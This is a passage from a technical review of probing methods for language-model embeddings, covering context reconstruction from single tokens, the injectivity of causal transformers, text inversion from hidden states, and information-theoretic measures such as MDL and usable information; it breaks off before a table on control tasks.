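Short function words and punctuation marks seem to collect context. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how well they could reconstruct the preceding text from a single token. They combine the token's vectors from all layers using learned weights, then pass the result through a small network to obtain one vector eᵢ. A copy of the language model receives eᵢ and learns to produce the text that came before token i. The score is

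Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where P is the probability that the copy assigns to the true preceding text. If that text is "the cat", and the copy gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and then "cat" one of 0.02, P is 0.01 and the score is about 4.6. Lower scores mean better reconstruction.

Razzhigaev and colleagues ran this experiment on Wikipedia fragments with models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. In all the models, reconstruction was on average best from determiners and punctuation marks, and reconstruction from nouns was among the worst.

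The score partly reflects the decoder's ability to predict text. The decoder is a trained language model, so once it has produced "the United", it can continue with "States" without using eᵢ, and the score does not correct for this. The problem matters less when comparing kinds of tokens, because the same decoder handles them all, but the text before a full stop may still be easier to predict than the text before a noun.

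Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted function words from test questions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 43.0% to 36.5%. They take this as a sign that models store context in these words, but deleting them also removes meaning and leaves text unlike what the model trained on. Deleting only the articles, which should be among the words that store the most context, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on MMLU and did not lower it on BABILong, a test of finding facts in long texts.

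McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with a test that is hard to pass by guessing. They trained small decoders to reproduce a sentence from the vector of its final period, using five layers from each of seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. One set of sentences followed the pattern "The spy helped the poet", with 80 occupations and 16 verbs. Any occupation could be the subject or the object, which makes about 100,000 possible sentences, so a decoder could almost never produce the right one from the pattern alone.

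The decoders reproduced these sentences without error for every model and layer. They typically reproduced more than 85% of lists of three to five unrelated nouns correctly, and more than 50% of sentences with varied and more complex structures. A reproduction counted as correct only if it matched the original word for word.

McCoy and colleagues then examined how the period's vector stores the sentence. They approximated the vector with a sum in which each term combines a vector for a word with a vector for its place in the sentence. For the complex sentences, this worked well when "place" meant the word's position counted from both ends, and substantially worse when it meant the word's grammatical role. The period's vector therefore seems to record mainly the position of each word, and a probe could itself derive the grammar from that information.

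A decoder can read this record even if the model doesn't use it. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma on small reasoning problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set the vectors of all periods and question marks to zero at one layer at a time, or kept those and set all the others to zero. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the model needed the punctuation vectors and could answer from them alone. The same was true of only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. So models may differ a good deal in how much they rely on punctuation, even if a decoder could read the sentence from the punctuation vectors in all of them.

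### What happens in the last layers

A causal model uses each token's vector both to provide information to later tokens through attention and to predict the next token. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* that these two uses compete within the vector. They built a transformer that separates them, and it predicted text better than a standard transformer of the same size.

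*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Ryan Kim, 2026) includes an ordinary 12-layer transformer for comparison. The model has 92 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables, and was trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. At each layer, a linear probe predicted the previous token, choosing from the 8,192 most common tokens or "other". Kim reports the probe's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the right answer. The last column of the table converts each loss back into a typical probability, e^(−loss).

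| Source of the probe's prediction | Loss | Typical probability of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer, layer 10 | 2.16 | 11.5% |
| Trained transformer, layer 12 | 3.98 | 1.9% |
| Frequencies of token pairs, given the current token | 5.24 | 0.5% |
| Untrained transformer, layer 12 | 7.11 | 0.08% |

The previous token stays fairly readable until the last two layers and then becomes harder to recover, though even the last layer reveals more about it than the current token alone would. This drop makes sense because later tokens never attend to the last layer's output. The model uses that output only to predict the next token, so information about the previous token is useful there only if it helps with that prediction.

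Kim also trained models with one stack of layers for storing context and another for predicting. In one with 12 layers in each stack, the probe's loss for the previous token was still 2.03 at the end of the storage stack. In the prediction stack, this loss rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while the next token became easier to read.

Information about the previous token can help the model predict repeated pairs of tokens. Suppose that a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and that "Ms" appears again a page later. The model can predict "Okafor" by finding a token that followed "Ms" before, which is easy if the vector for "Okafor" records that "Ms" preceded it. When Kim disabled the three attention heads in the ordinary transformer that attended most to the previous token, the model's loss on such repeated pairs rose by 0.300. Disabling heads that attended little to the previous token raised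 it by only 0.018.

Large language models learn to keep this information during training. A probe on Kim's untrained transformer did worse than guessing from the current token. Zhang and Bowman, however, could identify neighbouring words more easily from untrained LSTMs than from trained ones. The architectures probably explain the difference. An LSTM's state favours recent words even before training, whereas untrained attention weights all earlier tokens almost equally.

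Kim's transformer is much smaller than Llama, and the abrupt change at the end may not occur in larger models. In Llama-2-7b, the accuracy of Feucht and colleagues' probes for the previous and current tokens of ordinary text fell more gradually across the layers. Some information about earlier words can also remain in the last layer of large models. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained linear probes on the last layer of Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. From the period after a sentence like "the actor will see the chef", the probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. The two results are compatible, because choosing among 77 nouns in a fixed sentence pattern is much easier than identifying any of 8,192 tokens in ordinary text.

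### Remembered words and predicted words

Feucht and colleagues' probes for the next token (offset +1) measure something different from Kunz and Kuhlmann's probes for the next word, because BERT had received the next word as input and Llama has not. BERT's vectors could therefore contain a trace of that word, while a probe on Llama can predict the next token only as far as the text so far makes it predictable. So accuracy for the next token rises through Llama's layers, while accuracy for the previous and current tokens falls.

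A vector can also contain predictions about tokens further ahead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, a causal model with 28 layers. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York", and they tried to recover "York" from the vector for "in". Their best method inserts this vector into a separate run of GPT-J, at the end of a short prompt made of learned vectors. They then add "New" and check whether the model continues with "York".

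The result matched GPT-J's original continuation more than 48% of the time. Guessing from the frequencies of token pairs achieved 20.1%, and linear probes did only somewhat better. Some of the method's accuracy comes from GPT-J's own ability to complete many names once it has the first word. Pal and colleagues also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text. The vector still seems to contribute a good deal. Pal and colleagues could read the token right after "in" best from the last layer, but the tokens after that best from the middle layers, so a vector from the middle of the network may contain information about both earlier words and predicted later ones.

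In "the horse raced past the barn fell", the main verb is "fell", and "raced past the barn" describes the horse. In "the horse raced past the barn", the main verb is "raced". A causal model gives "raced" the same vector in both sentences, because it computes the vector only from the words up to that point. If a grammar probe labels "raced" as the main verb, the label can only reflect what is likely given those words, even when it is correct.

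### Choosing a token and a layer

A probe of a causal model must therefore use a token that comes late enough for the answer to be settled, such as "tired" or "wide" in the sentences about the chicken. The final period comes after all the words, but its vector can preserve the whole sentence in order, so a probe that succeeds there gives especially weak evidence that the model itself worked out the answer.

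Common words pose a similar but smaller problem. For example, the shortcut for finding the main auxiliary works if the vector for "can" records a preceding "that". In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, the vectors for one-token subjects preserved the previous token almost perfectly. If the vector for "can" does the same, the shortcut also works in Llama.

A probe at the last token of a name or a split word has less information about earlier tokens available to it. Success there is only somewhat better evidence that the model computed the property, because the lost information may mostly be about pieces of the name, while a grammar probe would more often need the words before it. Comparisons between kinds of words also become harder to interpret. If a probe does better on short function words than on long names, the number of tokens in each may be part of the reason.

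Researchers often report the layer where their probe does best, which may be the layer where information about other words is easiest to extract from a word's vector. A probe can also guess many labels from the word's identity alone. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify a token from its own vector in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and other models. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. Guessing labels from the word's identity should therefore be easiest in the early layers and hardest around the middle.

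Embeddings in the last layers also reflect the model's prediction of the next word. A probe for the subject's number might succeed there because the model predicts "is" rather than "are". The probe would then at least be detecting something the model had computed, but its success would not show that the model represents number separately from its prediction.

An easy precaution is to run the neighbouring-word identity task on the same tokens and layers as the grammar probe. If the grammar probe does best at a layer where the previous word is hard to identify, it is less likely to be relying on that word. However, a few very common words, such as "that", may still be identifiable at layers where average accuracy is low.

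## Whether one embedding identifies the whole input, and what "information" then means

Probes recover a token's neighbours only some of the time, and much more easily from some tokens and layers than from others. However, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a causal model, a single token's embedding almost certainly determines the entire text up to that token. This makes it harder to say what a successful probe shows, because an embedding that determines the text also determines everything that can be computed from the text, whether or not the model computed it.

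### The theorem and its proof

A mapping is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Here the inputs are all texts up to some maximum length, and the output is the embedding r(s; θ) of the last token of text s. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a causal transformer that starts from random parameters and goes through any finite number of training steps. With probability 1, the following then holds for every pair of texts:

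s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The result holds only "almost surely" because there are exceptions. For example, if two vocabulary entries had exactly the same vector, swapping one for the other would not change the embedding, but someone would have to set the parameters that way on purpose.

The proof first shows that, for a fixed text s, each number in the embedding r(s; θ) is a real-analytic function of the parameters θ. A function is real-analytic if it equals a power series around every point, as polynomials and exponentials do. Transformers consist of such functions, including the exponentials that turn attention scores into weights, and combining real-analytic functions yields another.

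Now take two different texts and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This is zero exactly when the two texts collide, meaning they have the same embedding. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, one without volume, like a line in a plane.

Suppose a toy model represents each word with one number: b for "black", w for "white" and c for "cat". If the attention weights for "cat" are 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on the previous token, its output is 0.7c + 0.3b in "black cat" and 0.7c + 0.3w in "white cat". The squared difference between these outputs is h = (0.3b − 0.3w)² = 0.09(b − w)², so they are equal only if b = w. In the plane of all pairs (b, w), the pairs with b = w form a line, and a pair drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of falling on it.

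The argument would fail for functions like max(0, x), which is zero for every negative x but not everywhere. Some older networks use this function, and in them two texts could have the same embedding across a whole region of parameters.

To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of parameters that gives the two texts different embeddings. If the texts differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues choose parameters that make the network pass on only the last token's vector and position. If the texts first differ somewhere earlier, they choose parameters that make the last token attend almost entirely to that position and copy the token there. The two embeddings differ in both cases, so the parameters for which these texts collide have measure zero. There are finitely many possible pairs of texts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero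 also has measure zero. A model with random parameters is therefore injective with probability 1 before training.

Training could still, in principle, move many different starting points into the collision set. Each step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. For a single parameter with loss θ²/2, the gradient is θ, so a step turns θ into (1 − η)θ. With η = 0.1, the possible values move closer together but stay spread out, whereas with η = 1, every starting value ends up at 0. If 0 caused a collision, every model would then have one.

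Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a step cannot do this to a transformer if the step size is between 0 and 1. Outside a set of measure zero, the step is locally reversible, so it can stretch or squeeze a region of parameters but cannot flatten it into a set with zero volume. The parameters therefore still have a continuous distribution after the step, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. It also applies when each step uses only a random batch of the training data, as is usual.

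Real training often clips large gradients or uses low-precision numbers. Both practices depart from these assumptions, and von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the guarantee may then fail.

### Which embeddings the theorem covers

The theorem concerns the last token of a text, but it extends to every token because a causal model gives each token the embedding it would have if the text ended there. In "the cat that can meow will sleep", the embedding of "can" almost surely differs from that of any token in any other text, unless the text up to and including that token is also exactly "the cat that can".

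The result also extends to almost every layer. The exception is layer 0, where the vector contains no context and so cannot identify it. A model cut off after layer 1 or any later layer is itself a causal transformer, and von Strauss works out the argument for each layer separately. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a similar extension to the model's output, arguing that the probabilities a model assigns to the next token almost surely identify the text as well.

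The theorem does not cover BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. A similar proof may well be possible, since BERT consists of the same kinds of functions. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, needed the same property for BERT and assumed it. They consider the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, which makes it infinitely unlikely that two sentences share a vector. That reasoning works for vectors drawn at random, but BERT computes its vectors, and a computation can easily send many inputs to one output. For example, if two sentences have the same word in the same position, BERT's layer 0 gives that word the same vector in both.

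### Looking for collisions

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so collisions could occur in practice even if they have probability zero in theory. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for them using 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other text collections and Python code. They compared the last-token embeddings of every pair of texts, about 5 billion comparisons per layer, in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B. No two embeddings were less than 0.000001 apart, the threshold they set for a collision. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last.

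Randomly sampled texts usually have little in common, so this is a fairly easy test. For a harder one, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten texts with the closest embeddings and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again none collided.

Von Strauss measured how close models come to a collision. For pairs of texts of the same length, he divided the distance between the two embeddings by the number of tokens that differ, and looked at the lowest values. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, these values shrank as texts got longer, so it takes more precision to tell long texts apart. He found no collisions at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits caused a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

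Nikolaou and colleagues, by contrast, found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that still computes precise embeddings, while rounding the activations makes the embeddings coarser. Von Strauss also found that the distances between embeddings grow in later layers mostly because the vectors get longer. Relative to the vectors' typical length, the distances stay roughly the same throughout the network.

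### Finding the text that fits

Injectivity guarantees that only one text fits an embedding, but it doesn't provide a way to find that text. Nikolaou and colleagues devised an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the text from the embeddings of all its tokens at one layer. The first embedding depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until the model produces a matching vector. Once the first token is known, the second embedding depends only on the second token, so SipIt can find it the same way, and it repeats this to the end of the text.

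For a text of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials (20 × 50,257). SipIt usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test texts of this length exactly, including ten random sequences of tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered shorter texts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B without error.

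A word-level probe has only one embedding, but SipIt needs the others to search token by token. Trying every ten-token text from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, trials. Nikolaou and colleagues note that exact recovery from the last embedding alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

A later method also depends on having all the embeddings. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, replace the unknown token with an arbitrary vector, adjust it gradually until GPT-2 produces the right embedding, and then look for a real token nearby. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and more steps. In a direct comparison, SipIt was faster and recovered every text. Most of the new method's errors involved common function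 words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. The embeddings do determine these words, so the errors come from the search, not from missing information.

Bell's *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) is about protecting stored embeddings by adding random noise. One attack takes a noisy embedding of a text's last token and ranks candidate texts, including up to 50,000 wrong ones, by how well their own embeddings match it. Bell tried 1,536 noise settings across five models. No setting both preserved at least half of the model's top predictions and held the best attack's success rate to 50% or less. One embedding is evidently enough to pick out a text from a large set of known candidates, and the information that makes this possible is hard to disturb without also disturbing the model's predictions.

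Recovering the input from one embedding is much harder without a list of candidates. Bell trained a decoder with 57 million parameters on 500,000 pairs, each containing a text and a single GPT-2 embedding. The decoder got 7.8% of the tokens right and never reproduced a whole text. A similar decoder that received the embeddings of all tokens reproduced 94% of 32-token texts exactly.

The low score partly reflects the decoder. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) used pretrained language models as decoders and recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages from a single embedding. McCoy and colleagues used much simpler sentences, which their decoders could reproduce without error from the embedding of the final period. How much text can be recovered from one embedding thus depends heavily on the decoder and the kind of text, while the theorem is the same in every case.

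### How much text fits into one vector

A sentence can be specified in far fewer bits than a current model's embedding can hold. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so 100 tokens take at most about 1,560 bits. An embedding of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, about 42 times as many.

The calculation also gives an upper limit. At 15.6 bits per token, the vector has room for about 4,200 arbitrary tokens. Beyond that length there are more possible texts than possible vectors, so some texts must collide, even though the theorem rules this out for numbers of unlimited precision. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) derives a similar limit on what a prompt can make a model produce. If each of a prompt's m vectors has d numbers, lies within a radius r and has precision ε, the number of different output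 sequences is at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

For one vector of 4,096 numbers and r/ε = 2¹⁵, this is about 2^65,536, which matches the 65,536 bits above.

Models can use a good part of this capacity. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) searched for an input vector that would make an unchanged model reproduce a given text. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, could reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector with at least 99% of the tokens correct. With random words, which the model cannot guess from one another, the maximum was 792 tokens. Each vector was optimised separately for its text, so these results show what a vector can hold. A vector that a model computes while reading a text serves other purposes and need not store the text in such a readable form.

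### Why "contains the label" becomes trivial

Probing studies often describe their results as showing how much information an embedding contains about a label. Pimentel and colleagues take this literally and use mutual information, the standard measure from information theory. For a label Y and an embedding R, it is

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known. If "love" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half, the uncertainty about its part of speech is 1 bit. If the embedding determines the part of speech, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

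The model computes the embedding from the sentence S and nothing else. It cannot add information about the label that the sentence did not already contain, which gives

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; S)

If the mapping is injective, it is also possible to compute the sentence from the embedding, at least in principle. By the same reasoning, the sentence then cannot contain more information about the label than the embedding does. The two quantities must be equal:

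I(Y; R) = I(Y; S)

The embedding therefore contains any label that the text determines, including the subject of the sentence and whether the sentence has a prime number of letters. (For a causal model, "the text" means the text up to the word in question.) Causal transformers are almost surely injective before training, so this is also true of an untrained network.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. Comparing it with a probe given only the word W would give I(Y; S) − I(Y; W), the information that context adds about the label. This quantity is the same for every injective model.

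They also reject the usual preference for simple probes. Any real probe leaves at least as much uncertainty as a perfect one would, so its result is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. Under this definition, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that reads the answer from the embedding.

Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They used a multilingual version of BERT and eleven languages, and for each estimate they trained 50 networks and chose the best. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits, of which 0.23 remained with BERT's embeddings and 0.39 with static ones. For Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT's embeddings and only 0.23 with static ones. If BERT's embeddings determine the word, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, they cannot contain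 less information than the word's static embedding. The probes failed to learn to extract that information with the training data they had. Pimentel and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead, though they do not define it.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) instead conclude from the same mathematics that mutual information is the wrong thing for a probe to measure. If every sentence had its own serial number, those numbers would have the same mutual information with any label as BERT's vectors do, yet the vectors are clearly more useful.

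### Counting the cost of learning the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the length of a message. Alice has a set of embeddings and their labels, and Bob has only the embeddings. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a probe that gave the right label a probability p, sending that label would take −log₂ p bits, so a better probe would make the message shorter. But Bob starts without the probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

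In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it for the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(Yᵢ₊₁ | Rᵢ₊₁)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ the size of the first block, and pᵢ the probability according to the probe trained on the first i blocks. Yᵢ₊₁ and Rᵢ₊₁ are the labels and embeddings of the next block.

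Suppose there are 1,000 words, four possible labels and two blocks. The first 100 labels take 2 bits each, or 200 bits. If the property is easy to extract, a probe trained on those 100 examples might give the right label a probability of 0.9. The other 900 labels then take 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 337 bits. If the property is harder to extract, the probability might be only 0.4 after the same 100 examples. The other 900 labels then take 1.32 bits each, for a total of about 1,390 bits. The second message is about four times as long, even if both probes would reach 0.9 with more data.

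A second version, the variational code, includes the probe itself in the message:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | rᵢ)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It compares a distribution β over the weights after training with a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, so weights that need little precision take few bits. The second term is the expected number of bits needed to send the labels, given those weights.

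Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo's vectors. For comparison, they trained probes to predict a tag they had assigned at random to each word type, which a probe can only memorise. The table shows the results for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Part of speech: accuracy | Part of speech: length | Random tags: accuracy | Random tags: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7% | 173 | 96.3% | 302 |
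| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 96 | 91.9% | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 115 | 89.4% | 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy is less than six points higher for the real labels than for the random ones, but the message for the random labels is more than five times as long. The variational code gave similar results. Zhang and Bowman had seen a related effect when they gave their probes less training data. Description length measures this effect without depending on one particular amount of data.

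It should expose a probe that has memorised thousands of combinations of neighbouring words, since learning them takes many examples. But it would not expose a probe that relies on a simple shortcut. A probe needs few examples to learn that an auxiliary right after "that" is probably not the main one, so a rule like this also produces a short message.

### Information that a given kind of probe can use

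Another approach, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), keeps the formula for mutual information but restricts the predictor. In the paper's example, an opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them.

Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains is now that of the best probe in the family:

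H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | R)]

The usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without the embedding:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

If an embedding has one number indicating whether the subject is plural and another indicating whether the verb is plural, and all four combinations are equally common, its mutual information with subject-verb agreement is 1 bit. But no linear probe can compute agreement from these two numbers, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If a later layer adds a number that is 1 when subject and verb agree and 0 when they don't, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

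A model's computation can increase usable information from one layer to the next, but it can't increase mutual information. Usable information is therefore closer to what people usually mean when they say that a model represents something. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on this idea to compare different models' representations.

Hewitt and colleagues extend the measure to what an embedding adds to a baseline B, such as the word's static embedding:

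I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In practice, they train one probe on B and R together and another on B with zeros in place of R, then subtract the second probe's score from the first's. The usual method, which trains one probe on R and another on B, can be misleading if R has lost something that B contains. For instance, an embedding that recorded parts of speech only for ambiguous words would, on its own, do worse than the static embedding, although it would contain exactly what the static embedding lacks.

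With the usual method, ELMo's first layer provided 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than the static embedding, and its second layer provided 0.16 bits more. With the corrected method, the values were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent drop between the layers was thus due to the word's own identity becoming harder to read. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information absent from the static embedding also persisted into much deeper layers than the usual method had suggested.

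Hewitt and colleagues used only static information about the word itself as the baseline, so the embedding gets credit for everything the context contributes, including copies of neighbouring words. Adding the neighbours' static embeddings to the baseline would remove the credit for copies that the probe could have read directly from those embeddings.

### Two readings of injectivity

Nikolaou and colleagues argue from their theorem that the last token's embedding is a sound foundation for probing because it faithfully encodes the whole input. If a probe fails, they write, "it is not because the information is missing". This helps to interpret failures such as the token erasure that Feucht and colleagues found.

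But most probing studies draw their conclusions from probes that succeed, and the theorem weakens those conclusions. If embeddings discarded most of the text, a successful probe would show that the model had kept the information needed to predict the label. Since embeddings discard nothing, some probe will succeed on any label that the text determines, given enough capacity and training data. The theorem supports claims about what an embedding contains, but Pimentel and colleagues showed that such claims are trivial.

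Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found the same problem in a different method for matching a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the functions connecting the two may be arbitrarily complex. Restricting these functions to linear ones avoids the problem, but only by assuming that networks encode information linearly. They see no principled way to weigh a function's complexity against its accuracy without such an assumption.

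Hewitt and colleagues accept this for probing. They treat the choice of the family V as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property, and deliberately don't say which family is right. A probe's success then means specifically that a function in V, such as a linear one, can extract the property from the embedding.

This measure still does not separate a property the model computed from one the probe infers from other words. If simple probes can read the identity of a neighbouring word, that is also usable information. If a linear probe finds the main auxiliary by checking for a preceding "that", the embedding represents the main auxiliary to a considerable extent by this measure, even if the model never identified it.

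## The hypothesis that a probe uses only the neighbouring words

Accuracy alone does not distinguish a probe that finds main auxiliaries by checking for a preceding "that" from one that reads hierarchical structure from the embedding. Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed the general hypothesis that probes use only the neighbouring words. They argue that the usual baselines and restrictions cannot rule it out, and that claims to have found linguistic structure in embeddings are therefore not well founded.

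### The step that fails

The case for word-level probing, which Lin and colleagues put most explicitly, runs as follows:

1. Whether a word has the property in question depends on other words in the sentence.
2. The probe receives the embedding of that one word.
3. The probe therefore cannot combine information about several words.
4. The probe nevertheless predicts the property accurately in new sentences.
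5. So the model must have combined the information and stored the result in the embedding.

A probe that receives only one word's embedding can still use information about the neighbouring words. If the vector for "can" records that the previous word was "that" and the next was "meow", even a linear probe can add up evidence from all three words.

Kunz and Kuhlmann go further, arguing that a probe should in principle be able to learn any task that a complete system built on the same model could learn, since attention and recurrence bring the context into every vector. This claim is a little too strong, because training such a system usually adjusts the model, while training a probe leaves the vectors unchanged.

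They describe a continuum. At one end, the embeddings contain nothing useful and the probe learns the task from scratch, while at the other, the embeddings directly record the linguistic property in a form that a human could interpret. Real embeddings probably lie somewhere in between, and a high probing score doesn't show where.

### The context-only hypothesis

Suppose a probe learns a task T from the embeddings of words wᵢ. The context-only hypothesis is that the probe learns T using only "information about the identity of the neighboring words" of each wᵢ. Kunz and Kuhlmann treat this hypothesis like a null hypothesis in statistics. They say that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in embeddings should be able to reject it by showing that the probe uses more than the neighbours' identities.

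The sensible reading of the hypothesis is that a probe uses the identities of the word and the words around it, mostly the nearest ones. Taken literally, the hypothesis leaves out the word itself, but a probe can use that too, and Kunz and Kuhlmann count it when they discuss part-of-speech tagging. They set no limit on how far away a neighbour may be.

The comparison with a null hypothesis is imperfect. If a coin is fair, the chance of at least 60 heads in 100 throws is about 3%, so 60 heads is some evidence against fairness. The context-only hypothesis doesn't predict a particular accuracy, because accuracy depends on how exactly the embedding preserves the neighbours and how well those neighbours predict the label. To reject the hypothesis, a researcher needs a baseline that contains the same information about the neighbours as the embedding and nothing else, and much of the dispute is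 about whether anyone can build one.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's probes could identify the next word from BERT's embeddings up to 62% of the time. This makes the hypothesis a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that any grammar probe uses only the neighbouring words.

### An embedding that only copies

A toy model makes the problem easier to see. Let the possible neighbours be "the", "a", "old" and "dogs", and let a word's embedding consist of eight numbers. The first four indicate which word stands on the left, and the last four which word stands on the right. With "the" on the left and "dogs" on the right, the embedding is

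(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

The model has copied two words and computed nothing. No number in the vector marks "the" and "a" as the same kind of word.

We can now train a linear probe to detect whether a word comes right after a determiner. It can learn the score x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is positive if the left neighbour is "the" or "a" and negative otherwise, so the probe is always right. It learned from the labels that "the" and "a" belong together, while the embedding supplied only copies of the neighbouring words.

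A different task is to detect whether exactly one of the two neighbours is a determiner. The sum l = x₁ + x₂ is 1 if the left neighbour is a determiner, and r = x₅ + x₆ is 1 if the right neighbour is. As with subject-verb agreement, no weighted sum of l and r gives the right answer in all four cases. If all combinations of neighbours are equally common, a linear probe's accuracy is therefore at most 75%, even if it gives "the" and "a" different weights.

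A probe with two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, l + r) and h₂ = max(0, l + r − 1), can solve the task using the score h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5.

| Left neighbour | Right neighbour | Exactly one determiner? | Linear score: l + r − 0.5 | Score with hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | Determiner | No | 1.5 (wrong) | −0.5 |
| Determiner | Other | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other | Determiner | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
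| Other | Other | No | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Restricting the probe to linear functions therefore prevents it from working out a property that depends on how the neighbouring words combine. The probe can still use the neighbours as a shortcut when each one contributes separate evidence, as "that" does for the main auxiliary.

The limit of 75% also depends on how common the four cases are. In "gave the boy a book", "boy" is between two determiners. If such words made up only 5% of the data, the linear probe in the table would be right 95% of the time, and most researchers would call that a success.

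If a linear probe did reach 100% on the balanced task, the embedding would have to contain something besides two separate copies. But that addition could be as simple as the unit h₂, and a layer with random weights can contain very similar units. So even this result would not show that the model had learned anything about determiners.

### Random labels and selectivity

Kunz and Kuhlmann review four kinds of baseline from earlier studies and find that none is enough to reject their hypothesis. The most influential are control tasks, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word type one of 45 tags at random, drawing each tag about as often as it occurs in real text. If "dog" gets the tag for adverbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence.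 A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows some of their results for the first layer of ELMo, in per cent.

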